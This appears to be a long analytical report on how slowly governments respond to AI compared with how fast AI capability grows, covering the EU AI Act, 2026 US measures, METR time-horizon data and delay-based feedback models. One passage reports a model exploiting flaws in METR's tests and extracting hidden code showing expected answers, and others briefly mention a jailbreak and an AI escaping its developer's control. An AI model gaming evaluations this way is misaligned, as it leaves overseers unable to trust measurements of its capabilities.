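The pause model has no measured values for how long governments take to respond to AI or how fast AI capability grows. Public records now give rough figures for both. Governments respond in three stages: officials notice a new capability, they decide on a rule, and the rule takes effect. Laws, orders and company announcements provide dates for most of these stages. The best-known growth figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

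### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The proposal regulated AI by its use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In December 2022, the EU's governments proposed to cover general-purpose AI in a common position that left the details for later. On June 14, 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position that added duties for the companies that build general-purpose models.

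The EU signed the AI Act on June 13, 2024, and it entered into force on August 1, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for general-purpose models began a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, 1,341 days after ChatGPT's release. More than half of that time came after the signing, because lawmakers chose to give companies and regulators time to prepare. Counting from GPT-3's release in June 2020 would add about two and a half years.

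The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. For stand-alone systems, the time from proposal to application is now more than six and a half years.

The postponement was also a slow correction. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a law to simplify the act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, calls that law the first formal set of amendments to the act. Garrigues reports that the EU's governments gave their final approval on June 29, 2026. The law took effect on July 27, six days before the duties would have begun.

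The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to Mondaq, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists new bans from December 2, 2026, including one on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. A model that describes the act's strictness with a single number would have trouble representing these changes, because the EU tightened some rules that summer and postponed others.

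### The American responses of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model could break into computer systems. By May the White House was considering a government review of AI models before their release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Mythos had prompted the idea.

President Trump pulled a draft order hours before a signing ceremony in May over concern that it would slow American firms in their race with China, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Duque (2026) reports in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* that Trump signed a version on June 2 that was narrower than many in Washington had expected. The order provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days. The administration reportedly finalised the details in early August but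 did not publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord with four voluntary commitments and no deadlines. Trump announced a task force on October 4 (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It had adopted its charter by October 15 (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Its officials met the companies on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

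The accord's deadline for hiring auditors falls 93 days after the signing, and 49 of those days passed between the charter and the meeting that set the dates. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so 93 days is a minimum for this stage.

In the table, the delays for both American responses start in mid-April, around when Anthropic restricted Mythos. That starting point is fairly arbitrary for the accord, which may have had other causes.

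| Response | Noticing (days) | Deciding (days) | Taking effect (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 196 | 365 | 780 | 1,341 |
| US review before release | about 20 | about 30 | about 60 | about 110 |
| US external auditors | about 20 | about 150 | 93 | about 260 |

The United States was much faster at every stage, partly because its responses are less demanding. Congress passed no law, and companies that break a voluntary commitment face no fine.

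### How fast capability grows

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes human experts, which METR estimates for software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, mostly by paying professionals to attempt them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. The tasks are self-contained and easy to score, unlike most jobs.

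In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates, using 228 tasks instead of 170:

| Period | Doubling time of the horizon (days) | Confidence interval (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 162–223 (older task set) |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 107–161 |
| Since 2024 | 89 | not given |

The measured doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as the period. With the older tasks and a slightly different set of models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

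A doubling of the time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's new tasks, an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had one of about 5.3 hours. Nearly half of the doublings between them fell in the easy range, so the trend since 2023 may overstate how fast models will improve on longer tasks.

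Errors in the human times seem to matter less for estimating pτ, which depends on the growth rate of the horizons and not on their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for experts who failed and for tasks where METR had to estimate the time. The doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

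Time horizons are harder to estimate for the newest models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is almost exactly the estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no improvement to a twelvefold increase. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

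Cheating also makes models' capabilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. In the title of a November assessment, METR staff wrote that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's measure thus became unreliable for the best models in the same months that the US government began to respond to them.

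Ramez Naam thinks that METR's trend misleads people about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect p, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections did. Four months of data from one company are too little to replace METR's trend, but they are a reason to treat the faster doubling times with caution.

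### The delays in units of growth

pτ is each delay multiplied by 0.693 and divided by a doubling time. The table includes one more American response, the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models on June 12, three days after the company released one of them to the public.

| Response | Delay (days) | pτ if capability doubles every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
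| EU duties for general-purpose models | 1,341 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 10.4 |
| US external auditors | about 260 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| US review before release | about 110 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| US withdrawal of two models | 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Across METR's interval for the 131-day figure, the EU's value ranges from 5.8 to 8.7 and the American review's from 0.47 to 0.71. Moving the start of the American count by two weeks changes the result in the 131-day column by less than 0.1.

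At every doubling time, the European delay is far above 2, the theoretical limit for linear controllers. If capability doubles every 196 days, the delay for auditors is below 1, the limit for a correction that responds only to the latest reading. It is not below 1 if capability doubles faster. The delay for review before release is always below 1 but above Åström's practical limit of 0.33, and only the delay for the withdrawal is comfortably below that limit.

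These figures are for creating a rule, but an existing rule can apply to the next model much sooner. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, a threshold for training computation. If capability doubles every 131 days, two weeks gives a pτ of 0.07. The delay falls a hundredfold for later models if the threshold still identifies the risky ones. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, the Commission will have to revise the threshold, and part of the longer delay will return.

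METR's horizon may also be the wrong quantity for p. The American review is mainly about hacking, which is only part of METR's tasks, and nobody has shown that risk doubles when task length does. The table omits the high-risk duties because the harm from a biased hiring tool has little to do with the length of the programming tasks it can finish.

These responses affect who may use a model, what its developer must document and who inspects the company. None of them directly slowed the growth of AI capability. A regulator who delays a release by 30 days gains time to prepare for the model, but the developer can keep training the next one.

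### The withdrawal and return of two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called chaotic. Anthropic had to withdraw both models. On June 26 the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, and on July 1 both models returned. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, treats the episode as part of a licensing system that exists in practice though not in law.

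According to HSF Kramer (2026), the administration defended its policy in general by arguing that growing risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure had to be balanced against America's lead in AI. The same argument can support acting on June 12. A model that helps people break into networks can do damage within days, and Congress had given no agency clear power to license AI models, so officials who wanted to act quickly had to use a law written for something else. The models returned 19 days later, which shows that the restriction was easy to undo.

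Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes the opposite case. It says that Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way to get round a model's safeguards) apparently prompted the government's decision, and that officials had no formal tests or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Because officials acted after the release, they disrupted customers who were already using the model. The government was also in a wider dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive.

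Other critics object to the whole approach. The intelligence firm Stratfor argues that limits on model releases will slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. It notes that OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 under government pressure, said such a process should not become the long-term default. A Just Security contributor wants stricter rules. The contributor finds it useful that the June order provides for a government benchmark to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold in cybersecurity, but argues that the administration weakened the order by keeping the review voluntary.

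A published benchmark would answer Transformer's most damaging criticism, because outsiders could check why a model was withdrawn and why it returned. Without one, the July return is hard to interpret. The 19-day episode was a fast correction that worked if Anthropic had fixed the weakness, but an overreaction followed by a reversal if officials decided that the danger had never been serious. A modeller would have to record these two cases very differently.

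### Has American policy already swung?

Federal AI policy has changed direction twice. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an order requiring companies that trained the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, and his administration then took a hands-off approach. In 2026 the controls returned. The James Madison Institute complained that the administration was rebuilding something remarkably similar to the old policy and arguably more intrusive.

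This looks like an oscillation with fairly regular intervals, of about 15 and 16 months. In the shower equation, steady swings last four times as long as the delay, so a full swing of 31 months would imply a delay of about eight months. But the Constitution fixed the date of the first turn, since new presidents take office on January 20 regardless of what has happened in AI. The pattern is also less clear outside the federal government. California passed its own safety law for advanced AI in September 2025, in the middle of the federal loosening.

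If delayed feedback caused the swings, strictness should follow perceived risk at a fairly steady lag, whichever party is in power, and rules should relax only after perceived risk has fallen. The loosening of 2025 fits this badly, because the measured time horizon of the best models had grown from a few minutes in early 2023 to about an hour by early 2025. Perceived risk could still have fallen if officials in 2023 had expected disasters that did not happen. Polls and testimony from the time could test this explanation, but so far it has only been fitted after the event. The lag has not been steady either. Biden's order came 11 months after ChatGPT, and Trump's came less than two months after officials could have started worrying about Mythos.

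A change of government explains 2025 much better than delayed feedback does. If changes of government drive policy, it should shift sharply when power changes hands and move little otherwise. The events of 2026 are harder to explain this way, because the president who had revoked the old controls introduced new ones without an election in between.

Those new controls look more like a reaction to single events. If so, rules should tighten suddenly within weeks of an alarming incident, at irregular intervals, and then relax gradually as attention fades. Mythos and the jailbreak report fit this pattern well, but no comparable event explains why the government relaxed its rules in January 2025.

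The best short account of what happened probably combines these explanations, with an election causing the loosening and an alarming model causing the tightening. It is a weak theory, however, because it uses a separate cause for each turn and so could fit almost any record with two turns. Events and feedback also overlap. If more capable models make alarming incidents more likely, reacting to incidents is one way a balancing loop works, as it may have been at NASA.

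Three years of data contain too few policy changes to separate these explanations. If each major change were equally likely to tighten or loosen the rules, regardless of earlier changes, three in a row would alternate in direction a quarter of the time. Six would alternate only about 3 per cent of the time, but at the present pace the sixth would not come until about 2030. Even six alternating changes would be poor evidence for feedback, since control of the White House often alternates too.

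Comparing countries could help separate the effects of politics from those of delay sooner, because all countries face the same models but hold elections at different times. In the summer of 2026, the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems while the United States was adding controls, which is evidence against a single global response to AI capability. But the EU had also elected a new parliament in 2024 and appointed a new Commission, so the comparison cannot yet separate the two effects.

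## What the cases share, and how AI capability would differ

Three years is too short a record to show whether late responses make AI policy oscillate. The earlier cases show more clearly what overshoot and oscillation each require.

| Case | What grows | How fast | Delay | Can it fall again? | Does overshoot damage the limit? | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT | DDT in fish | Follows past use | 11 years from the peak in use to the peak in fish | Yes, slowly | No | One overshoot |
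| World3 | Industry and population | Output doubles in about 19 years | Up to 20 years for some pollution, 70 for population | Yes | Yes | Overshoot and collapse |
| Ozone layer | CFCs in the air | Follows past emissions | 13 years from warning to treaty | Yes, slowly | No | One overshoot |
| Beer game | Orders and stock | No growth of its own | 3 to 4 weeks, longer in shortages | Yes | No | Oscillation, about 21 weeks |
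| COVID-19 | Infections | Doubled in 2.5 to 3.4 days | 11 to 16 days | Yes | No | One overshoot under lockdown, waves when people relaxed |
| Shuttle safety and banking | Hidden risk | Unknown | Years to decades | Yes | Sometimes, if overseers lose credibility | Irregular rises and falls in strictness |
| Itkin's simulated regulator | Share of risky actors | Doubles in 0.69 time units when rare | Unstable beyond 1.26 time units | Yes | No | Bounded oscillation |
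| Pause model | AI capability | Yearly doubling in the examples | Not measured | Only in the equations | No | Plateau, overshoot or swings |
| AI policy since 2023 | Length of tasks AI can do | Doubles in 89 to 196 days | 3 days to 3.7 years | Not so far | Unknown | Two changes of direction, cause unclear |

The length of the delay does not determine whether a system overshoots once or oscillates. Lags of a decade or more produced a single overshoot of DDT and CFCs, which governments phased out and did not bring back when levels fell. In the beer game, a delay of four weeks was enough to make stocks oscillate, as players ordered too much, then too little, then too much again.

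COVID-19 offers the best comparison, because the same virus produced a single overshoot under a sustained lockdown but repeated waves where people relaxed their precautions as deaths fell. Oscillation therefore requires a quantity that can fall, a correction that relaxes when it does, and a delay that is long enough, given the strength of the response.

A system collapses only if overuse reduces the limit itself. This happens in World3, and it happened to the simulated NASA safety authority, which lost the credibility it needed to recover. The ozone layer rebuilds itself, so decades of excess chlorine did not cause a collapse. This part of the comparison is more a check of the logic than independent evidence, because World3's builders wrote the damage to the limit into the model.

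AI capability appears to lack the first condition for oscillation, because banning a model does not make researchers forget how to build it.

### A minimal model of AI capability

A model with two stocks is enough to show what difference this makes. Let c be the logarithm of capability, measured in doublings, and let r be strictness, the number of doublings a year by which rules slow growth:

c'(t) = g − r(t)
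r'(t) = a[c(t−τ) − c*] − d r(t)

Without rules, capability grows by g doublings a year. The regulator responds to capability as it was one delay earlier, adding strictness at rate a for each doubling above the tolerated level c*. Existing strictness erodes at rate d as rules lapse or enforcement weakens. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured a or d and no government has published a c*. The examples here use g = 1, a = 1 and d = 0.5 per year.

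Capability can hold steady only when r equals g, and it is then dg/a above the tolerated level, or half a doubling in this example. The excess is permanent because rules keep eroding and the regulator replaces them only while capability is above that level.

To find the critical delay, let u be a small departure from that steady level. The two equations combine into u'' + d u' + a u(t−τ) = 0, and the trial solution e^(λt) gives λ² + dλ + a e^(−λτ) = 0. Then:

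1. Set λ = iω, as for the shower. The real parts give ω² = a cos ωτ and the imaginary parts give dω = a sin ωτ.
2. Square both and add them: ω⁴ + d²ω² = a². With a = 1 and d = 0.5, ω is 0.94 per year, so a full swing takes 2π/ω, or about 6.7 years.
3. Divide the imaginary part by the real part: tan ωτ = d/ω = 0.53. So ωτ is 0.49, and the critical delay is 0.49/0.94, or about 0.52 years.

With a one-year delay, each swing lasts 7.6 years and is nearly three times the size of the one before. If rules never eroded (d = 0), any delay would make the swings grow.

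The critical delay does not depend on the growth rate g, whereas in the pond everything depended on growth during one delay. The difference arises because this model uses the logarithm of capability. Extra algae breed more algae, but an extra doubling of capability does not speed up the next doubling. Faster growth therefore makes the overshoot larger without making the loop less stable.

If AI accelerated AI research, the feedback loop would become unstable at shorter delays. If each extra doubling of capability raised the growth rate by 0.2 doublings a year, the critical delay would drop from 0.52 to 0.30 years. If the increase were at least 0.5, the rate at which rules erode, the loop would not settle even with no delay.

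A gentler regulator can tolerate a longer delay but has to accept a larger permanent excess. Halving a raises the critical delay to 1.08 years and the permanent excess from half a doubling to one doubling. Both depend mainly on d/a, so a regulator of this kind who can cope with a year's delay has to accept about a year's growth above the tolerated level or set a correspondingly lower target.

### When capability cannot fall

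If we change the first equation so that c stops rising when r exceeds g but never falls, capability still climbs past the tolerated level, then stops rising once strictness matches growth. With c* fixed, it never rises again.

When strictness first reaches g, it is not yet falling, so the capability the regulator sees must be at least dg/a above c*. Actual capability is at least as high, because the regulator's information is old. Since capability cannot fall, the regulator always has enough reason to replace rules as they erode. The result is a single lasting overshoot and a permanent halt instead of a swing.

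The halt need not be permanent if safety work, such as better monitoring or stronger network defenses, raises c* by making a given capability less dangerous. The last column assumes that such work raises c* by half a doubling a year, that the regulator compares each reading of capability with c* on the date of that reading, and that strictness cannot go below zero.

| Delay (years) | Peak above a fixed c* (doublings) | Peak as a multiple of the tolerated capability | If c* rises by half a doubling a year |
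|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | Growth slows but never stops |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.1 | Growth stops for 2.5 years in every 8.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 8.2 | Growth stops for 5.1 years in every 13.3 |

With longer delays, growth alternates with halts. After a halt, c* catches up with capability and the rules erode, but the regulator doesn't see the renewed growth until one delay later. By then capability is well above the tolerated level again. In all three rows, long-run growth averages half a doubling a year, the rate at which c* rises. A late regulator therefore gets the same long-run growth as a prompt one, but with longer halts and more time at dangerous levels.

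The permanent halt depends on a regulator who never gives up and a tolerated level that never changes. The history of shuttle safety and banking is a reason to doubt that real regulators would be so persistent. A government facing a ten-year halt might also decide to tolerate more risk, which would raise c* without making anyone safer.

A pause in development also leaves some risk in place. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having a model of a given strength in use. A pause removes only the danger from training. If the existing model carries a 1 per cent monthly risk of catastrophe, the risk over a year-long pause is about 11 per cent.

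In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model, much as a rising c* does in the minimal model. Gan treats the productivity of that research as unknown and calls it the paper's central uncertainty. The length of a halt in the minimal model depends on the same unknown.

### Which quantity belongs in the loop

So far the regulator has watched capability, but people are harmed by AI's effects, which may spread much more slowly than capability grows. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capability to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already classed AI with electricity and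 the internet, as a transformative but "normal" technology, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that people have taken up AI much faster than earlier technologies, yet large effects on the whole economy have not appeared. This is consistent with AI spreading slowly, but also with the early stage of a delayed boom, since electricity took decades to raise measured productivity. Advanced AI might also help organisations adopt it, in which case older technologies would be a poor guide.

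The choice of variable makes a large difference. If capability doubles every six months, it quadruples before a response that takes a year arrives. If harm is proportional to how widely businesses use AI, and that use doubles every two years, harm grows by about 41 per cent over the same year.

Regulators should not always watch effects, because when the danger comes directly from capability, waiting for effects only adds delay. Suppose the regulator in the minimal model (with capability free to fall) watches effects that gradually catch up with capability. If the effects trail capability by more than about eight months on average, the loop no longer settles, even with no other delay.

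The variable a regulator should track therefore depends on the harm. Damage from a biased hiring tool grows with the number of employers who use it, so a regulator can track use. A model that finds new ways into computer networks may do serious harm in the hands of a few people, so the best model available to attackers matters more than the number of users. A system could escape its developer's control before release, so for that risk the regulator needs to know what companies have built internally. A single feedback loop cannot represent all three harms, and a slow response could be adequate for hiring tools but useless for the others.

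Companies will adapt to whatever regulators measure. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies learn to satisfy regulatory categories while harm moves elsewhere, and it recommends simulating rules before adopting them. In the minimal model, measured capability would then stop rising at the tolerated level while actual capability kept growing.

### A delay inside AI research

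Delay also affects the reinforcing loop, in which AI helps to build better AI. A delay in research slows the growth of capability, whereas a delay in regulation lets capability grow further.

Some models of AI research have a singularity, meaning that capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, show that a fixed delay removes it. They suppose that an improvement speeds up research only after developers deploy it, D months later. With B standing for a power of capability, their equation simplifies to

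B'(t) = C B(t−D)^m

Here C is a constant and m compares the returns to research effort with the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If m is above 1 and there is no delay, B becomes infinite at a finite date. With a delay of D months, the right side during the next D months depends only on past values of B. Those are finite, so B stays finite through those months, and the same argument applies to each following period of D months.

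Adding a delay removes the singularity, but growth can still be extremely fast. With an m of 1.386 and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months, capability reaches infinity in about 17 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold in total 6.4 months later. No regulator with a delay of a year or more could keep up with that.

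Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. A singularity requires the time for one cycle of the research loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord expects the fastest period of growth to end when developers can no longer shorten that time. Li and colleagues' result assumes that all of AI's contribution to research is subject to the delay, and it would not hold if some improvements took effect immediately.

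Slowing capability growth is also not enough for oversight to keep pace. Li and colleagues give an example in which developers move a growing share of their AI workforce from capability research to oversight research. This changes capability growth from a singularity to an exponential. But in the example, oversight gets harder to improve as it advances, and grows only about as fast as the square root of capability. By the time capability is a million times its starting level, 99.9 per cent of the workforce is on oversight, yet oversight has grown only about 1,400-fold.

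Li and colleagues chose those values to prove that the outcome is possible, and they caution that the paper does not show that safety spending is useless. In the minimal model's terms, policy can reduce g and still fail if c* rises too slowly. Li and colleagues recommend measuring the productivity of oversight research as well as its funding.

### When an overshoot is survivable

A system can cross a dangerous threshold without disaster if the crossing is short enough. Climate scientists have worked this out for tipping points, thresholds beyond which a system such as an ice sheet shifts to a different state and may not return. Just past the threshold, the system can no longer stay in its old state, but it moves away slowly at first. If the pressure on it drops in time, it can return.

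Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, calculated how long a system has. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, put the result in a convenient form. Let χ be the size of the overshoot, as a fraction of the distance between the threshold and the safe level to which the pressure returns. Let T be the time the system takes to recover from small disturbances at that safe level, and t the time spent above the threshold. The system survives if

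χ < 16T²/t²

The system can survive an overshoot equal to that distance for up to 4T, and an overshoot a quarter as large for up to 8T. Doubling the time above the threshold cuts the survivable overshoot to a quarter.

A short, large overshoot can therefore be safer than a long, small one. In a simple model of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues set the threshold at 4 °C of global warming. The circulation shut down when warming peaked at 5 °C and took about 3,500 years to return to 1.5 °C, but not when it peaked at 6 °C and returned in 1,150 years. In their models, the Atlantic circulation and ice caps could survive above their thresholds for centuries, but the Indian monsoon and the Amazon forest could do so for only years or decades.

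*Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the law holds for small overshoots, but that the boundary follows a different curve for large ones. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber also show that random shocks can tip a system that never crosses its threshold. In linked systems, a change in one can push another over its own threshold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) finds that as the link gets stronger, the second system goes from no overshoot to a safe one and then to an unsafe one.

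For AI, the hardest condition to meet is that the pressure must fall back. If capability passes the threshold c* and cannot fall, it stays above the threshold unless c* rises, and even a tiny overshoot of a true tipping point eventually tips the system. Safety work can end the overshoot by raising c*.

The stop-and-go runs give a rough idea of how delay affects overshoot. Suppose real danger begins at a level that stays one doubling above c* as c* rises. With no delay, capability never gets that high. With a one-year delay, it barely reaches the danger level. With a two-year delay, it exceeds that level by up to half a doubling for about three years. With a four-year delay, the excess reaches one and a half doublings and lasts about seven years. By the inverse-square law, doubling the delay from two years to four means a system must be about four times as slow to tip if it is to withstand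 the overshoot.

Nobody knows whether society has tipping points of this kind for AI, or how slowly it would reach them. Schools or labour markets might take years to change irreversibly, which would leave some time for a late correction, but a large cyberattack could be over in hours.

According to Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Peter Cox, one of the 2021 paper's four authors, took its results to mean that slowing and reversing warming is always worthwhile. Another researcher, Lade, feared that the public would see them as permission to do nothing for a century. Lade's concern seems the stronger one for AI, because nobody has shown that AI capability can be reversed.

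### Comparing the remedies

The table uses the minimal model to compare what a regulator could change. Every row starts from a one-year delay, a fixed c* and capability that doubles yearly. The last column applies only if capability could fall.

| Change | Peak above c* (doublings) | Longest delay that settles (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.52 |
| Cut the delay to six months | 1.5 | 0.52 |
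| Halve the growth rate | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Respond to the trend | 1.0 | 1.06 |
| Count rules under way | 2.1 | No limit in principle |
| Count rules under way and forecast growth | 1.1 | No limit in principle |

Beer game players could have avoided most of their problems by counting the orders they had placed but not yet received. Counting pending rules in the same way would not lower the first peak in AI capability. A regulator who subtracts the effect of pending rules from a year-old measurement, without adding the growth since then, still underestimates capability by a year's growth. To reduce the overshoot, the regulator also has to forecast growth. Counting pending rules does prevent later swings, but this matters much less if capability cannot fall.

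A regulator that responds to the trend is making a simple forecast. In the table, it takes last year's capability and adds a year's growth at last year's rate. This halves the peak without slowing anybody down in advance, so it looks like the least disruptive remedy if the trend is right. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 196 days. Over a one-year delay, forecasts based on the fastest and slowest estimates differ by more than two doublings, which is as large as the overshoot they were supposed to prevent. Over a one-month delay, they differ by less than a fifth of a doubling, so faster reporting makes forecasts more accurate and also reduces the need for them.

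Telling whether growth is accelerating is even harder. Li and colleagues study an observer who knows the original rate of progress and exactly how fast it would accelerate, and who accepts a 5 per cent chance of error either way. If each improvement is a 10 per cent step, their approximate formula implies that the observer needs to see about 29 of them, which leaves about a third of the expected time to the singularity. If each improvement is a doubling, about eight are enough, but only about a tenth of the time is left. Real observers know much less, so waiting for firm proof of acceleration is a poor plan.

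Slower growth works without good forecasts. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who does not know what a company has learned about a technology's dangers or how much risk it wants to take. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The company has an incentive to go faster than that, so if it goes slower, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution helps everybody.

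Unlike other rules with the same guarantee, such a cap also gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. This would be an advantage over the banking rules that eroded, although the theorem assumes a regulator who keeps caring about the public's interests and does not answer to lobbyists.

Gan estimates the possible downsides of a slower pace. The regulator limits the monthly risk of catastrophe and also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, because a rival might otherwise catch up. A laboratory can meet both conditions by first putting all its computing power into safety research and then following its original development path. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into more safety research.

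When safety research is barely productive enough for a plan of this kind to keep both promises, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, they lose 4.1 per cent under the cheapest version. These numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. If safety research is much less productive, no policy can keep both promises.

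All of these remedies produce false alarms. If a year's pause does one unit of harm and the disaster it would prevent does twenty, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 5 per cent. A regulator who pauses right at that threshold will pause unnecessarily 19 times out of 20 and still have made sensible decisions, though the public may not see them that way. If each false alarm makes people less willing to support the next pause, it does more harm than the loss of services alone, and the regulator should wait for somewhat stronger evidence. The harm also depends on how easily the regulator can lift a pause, but a mistaken pause can be corrected, unlike a missed warning about something irreversible.

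### Adopting slowly instead of correcting late

A society could also avoid relying on corrections by adopting a technology slowly from the start. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how slow that adoption should be. In the model, every sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

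The planner learns how risky the technology is by waiting to see whether a disaster occurs. In the numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Twenty years without one lower the estimated chance to about 8 per cent, so more sectors can switch. After a disaster, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

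Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology does more harm where people cannot abandon it. Faster growth also moves more of the benefits into the distant future, so a short wait loses relatively little. The result reverses when the damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

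The great advantage of this approach over late correction is that nobody needs to react in time. But in the example, there is an 80 per cent chance that the technology was safe all along and people gave up decades of benefits for nothing. The planner in the model also learns at the same speed however many sectors have switched to the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about misuse, so trying the technology in a few sectors could then be better than waiting.

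The example concerns a technology whose productivity takes decades to double. It is little help in deciding how fast a laboratory should develop AI, and a laboratory with a rival one year behind could not keep to a 40-year schedule. It applies better to the spread of AI through schools, courts or hospitals, since governments control much of that. A narrower version of the policy restricts only the sectors where the technology could do the most harm and lets firms in other sectors make their own choices about adopting it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when firms ignore part of the damage they might cause, some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation.
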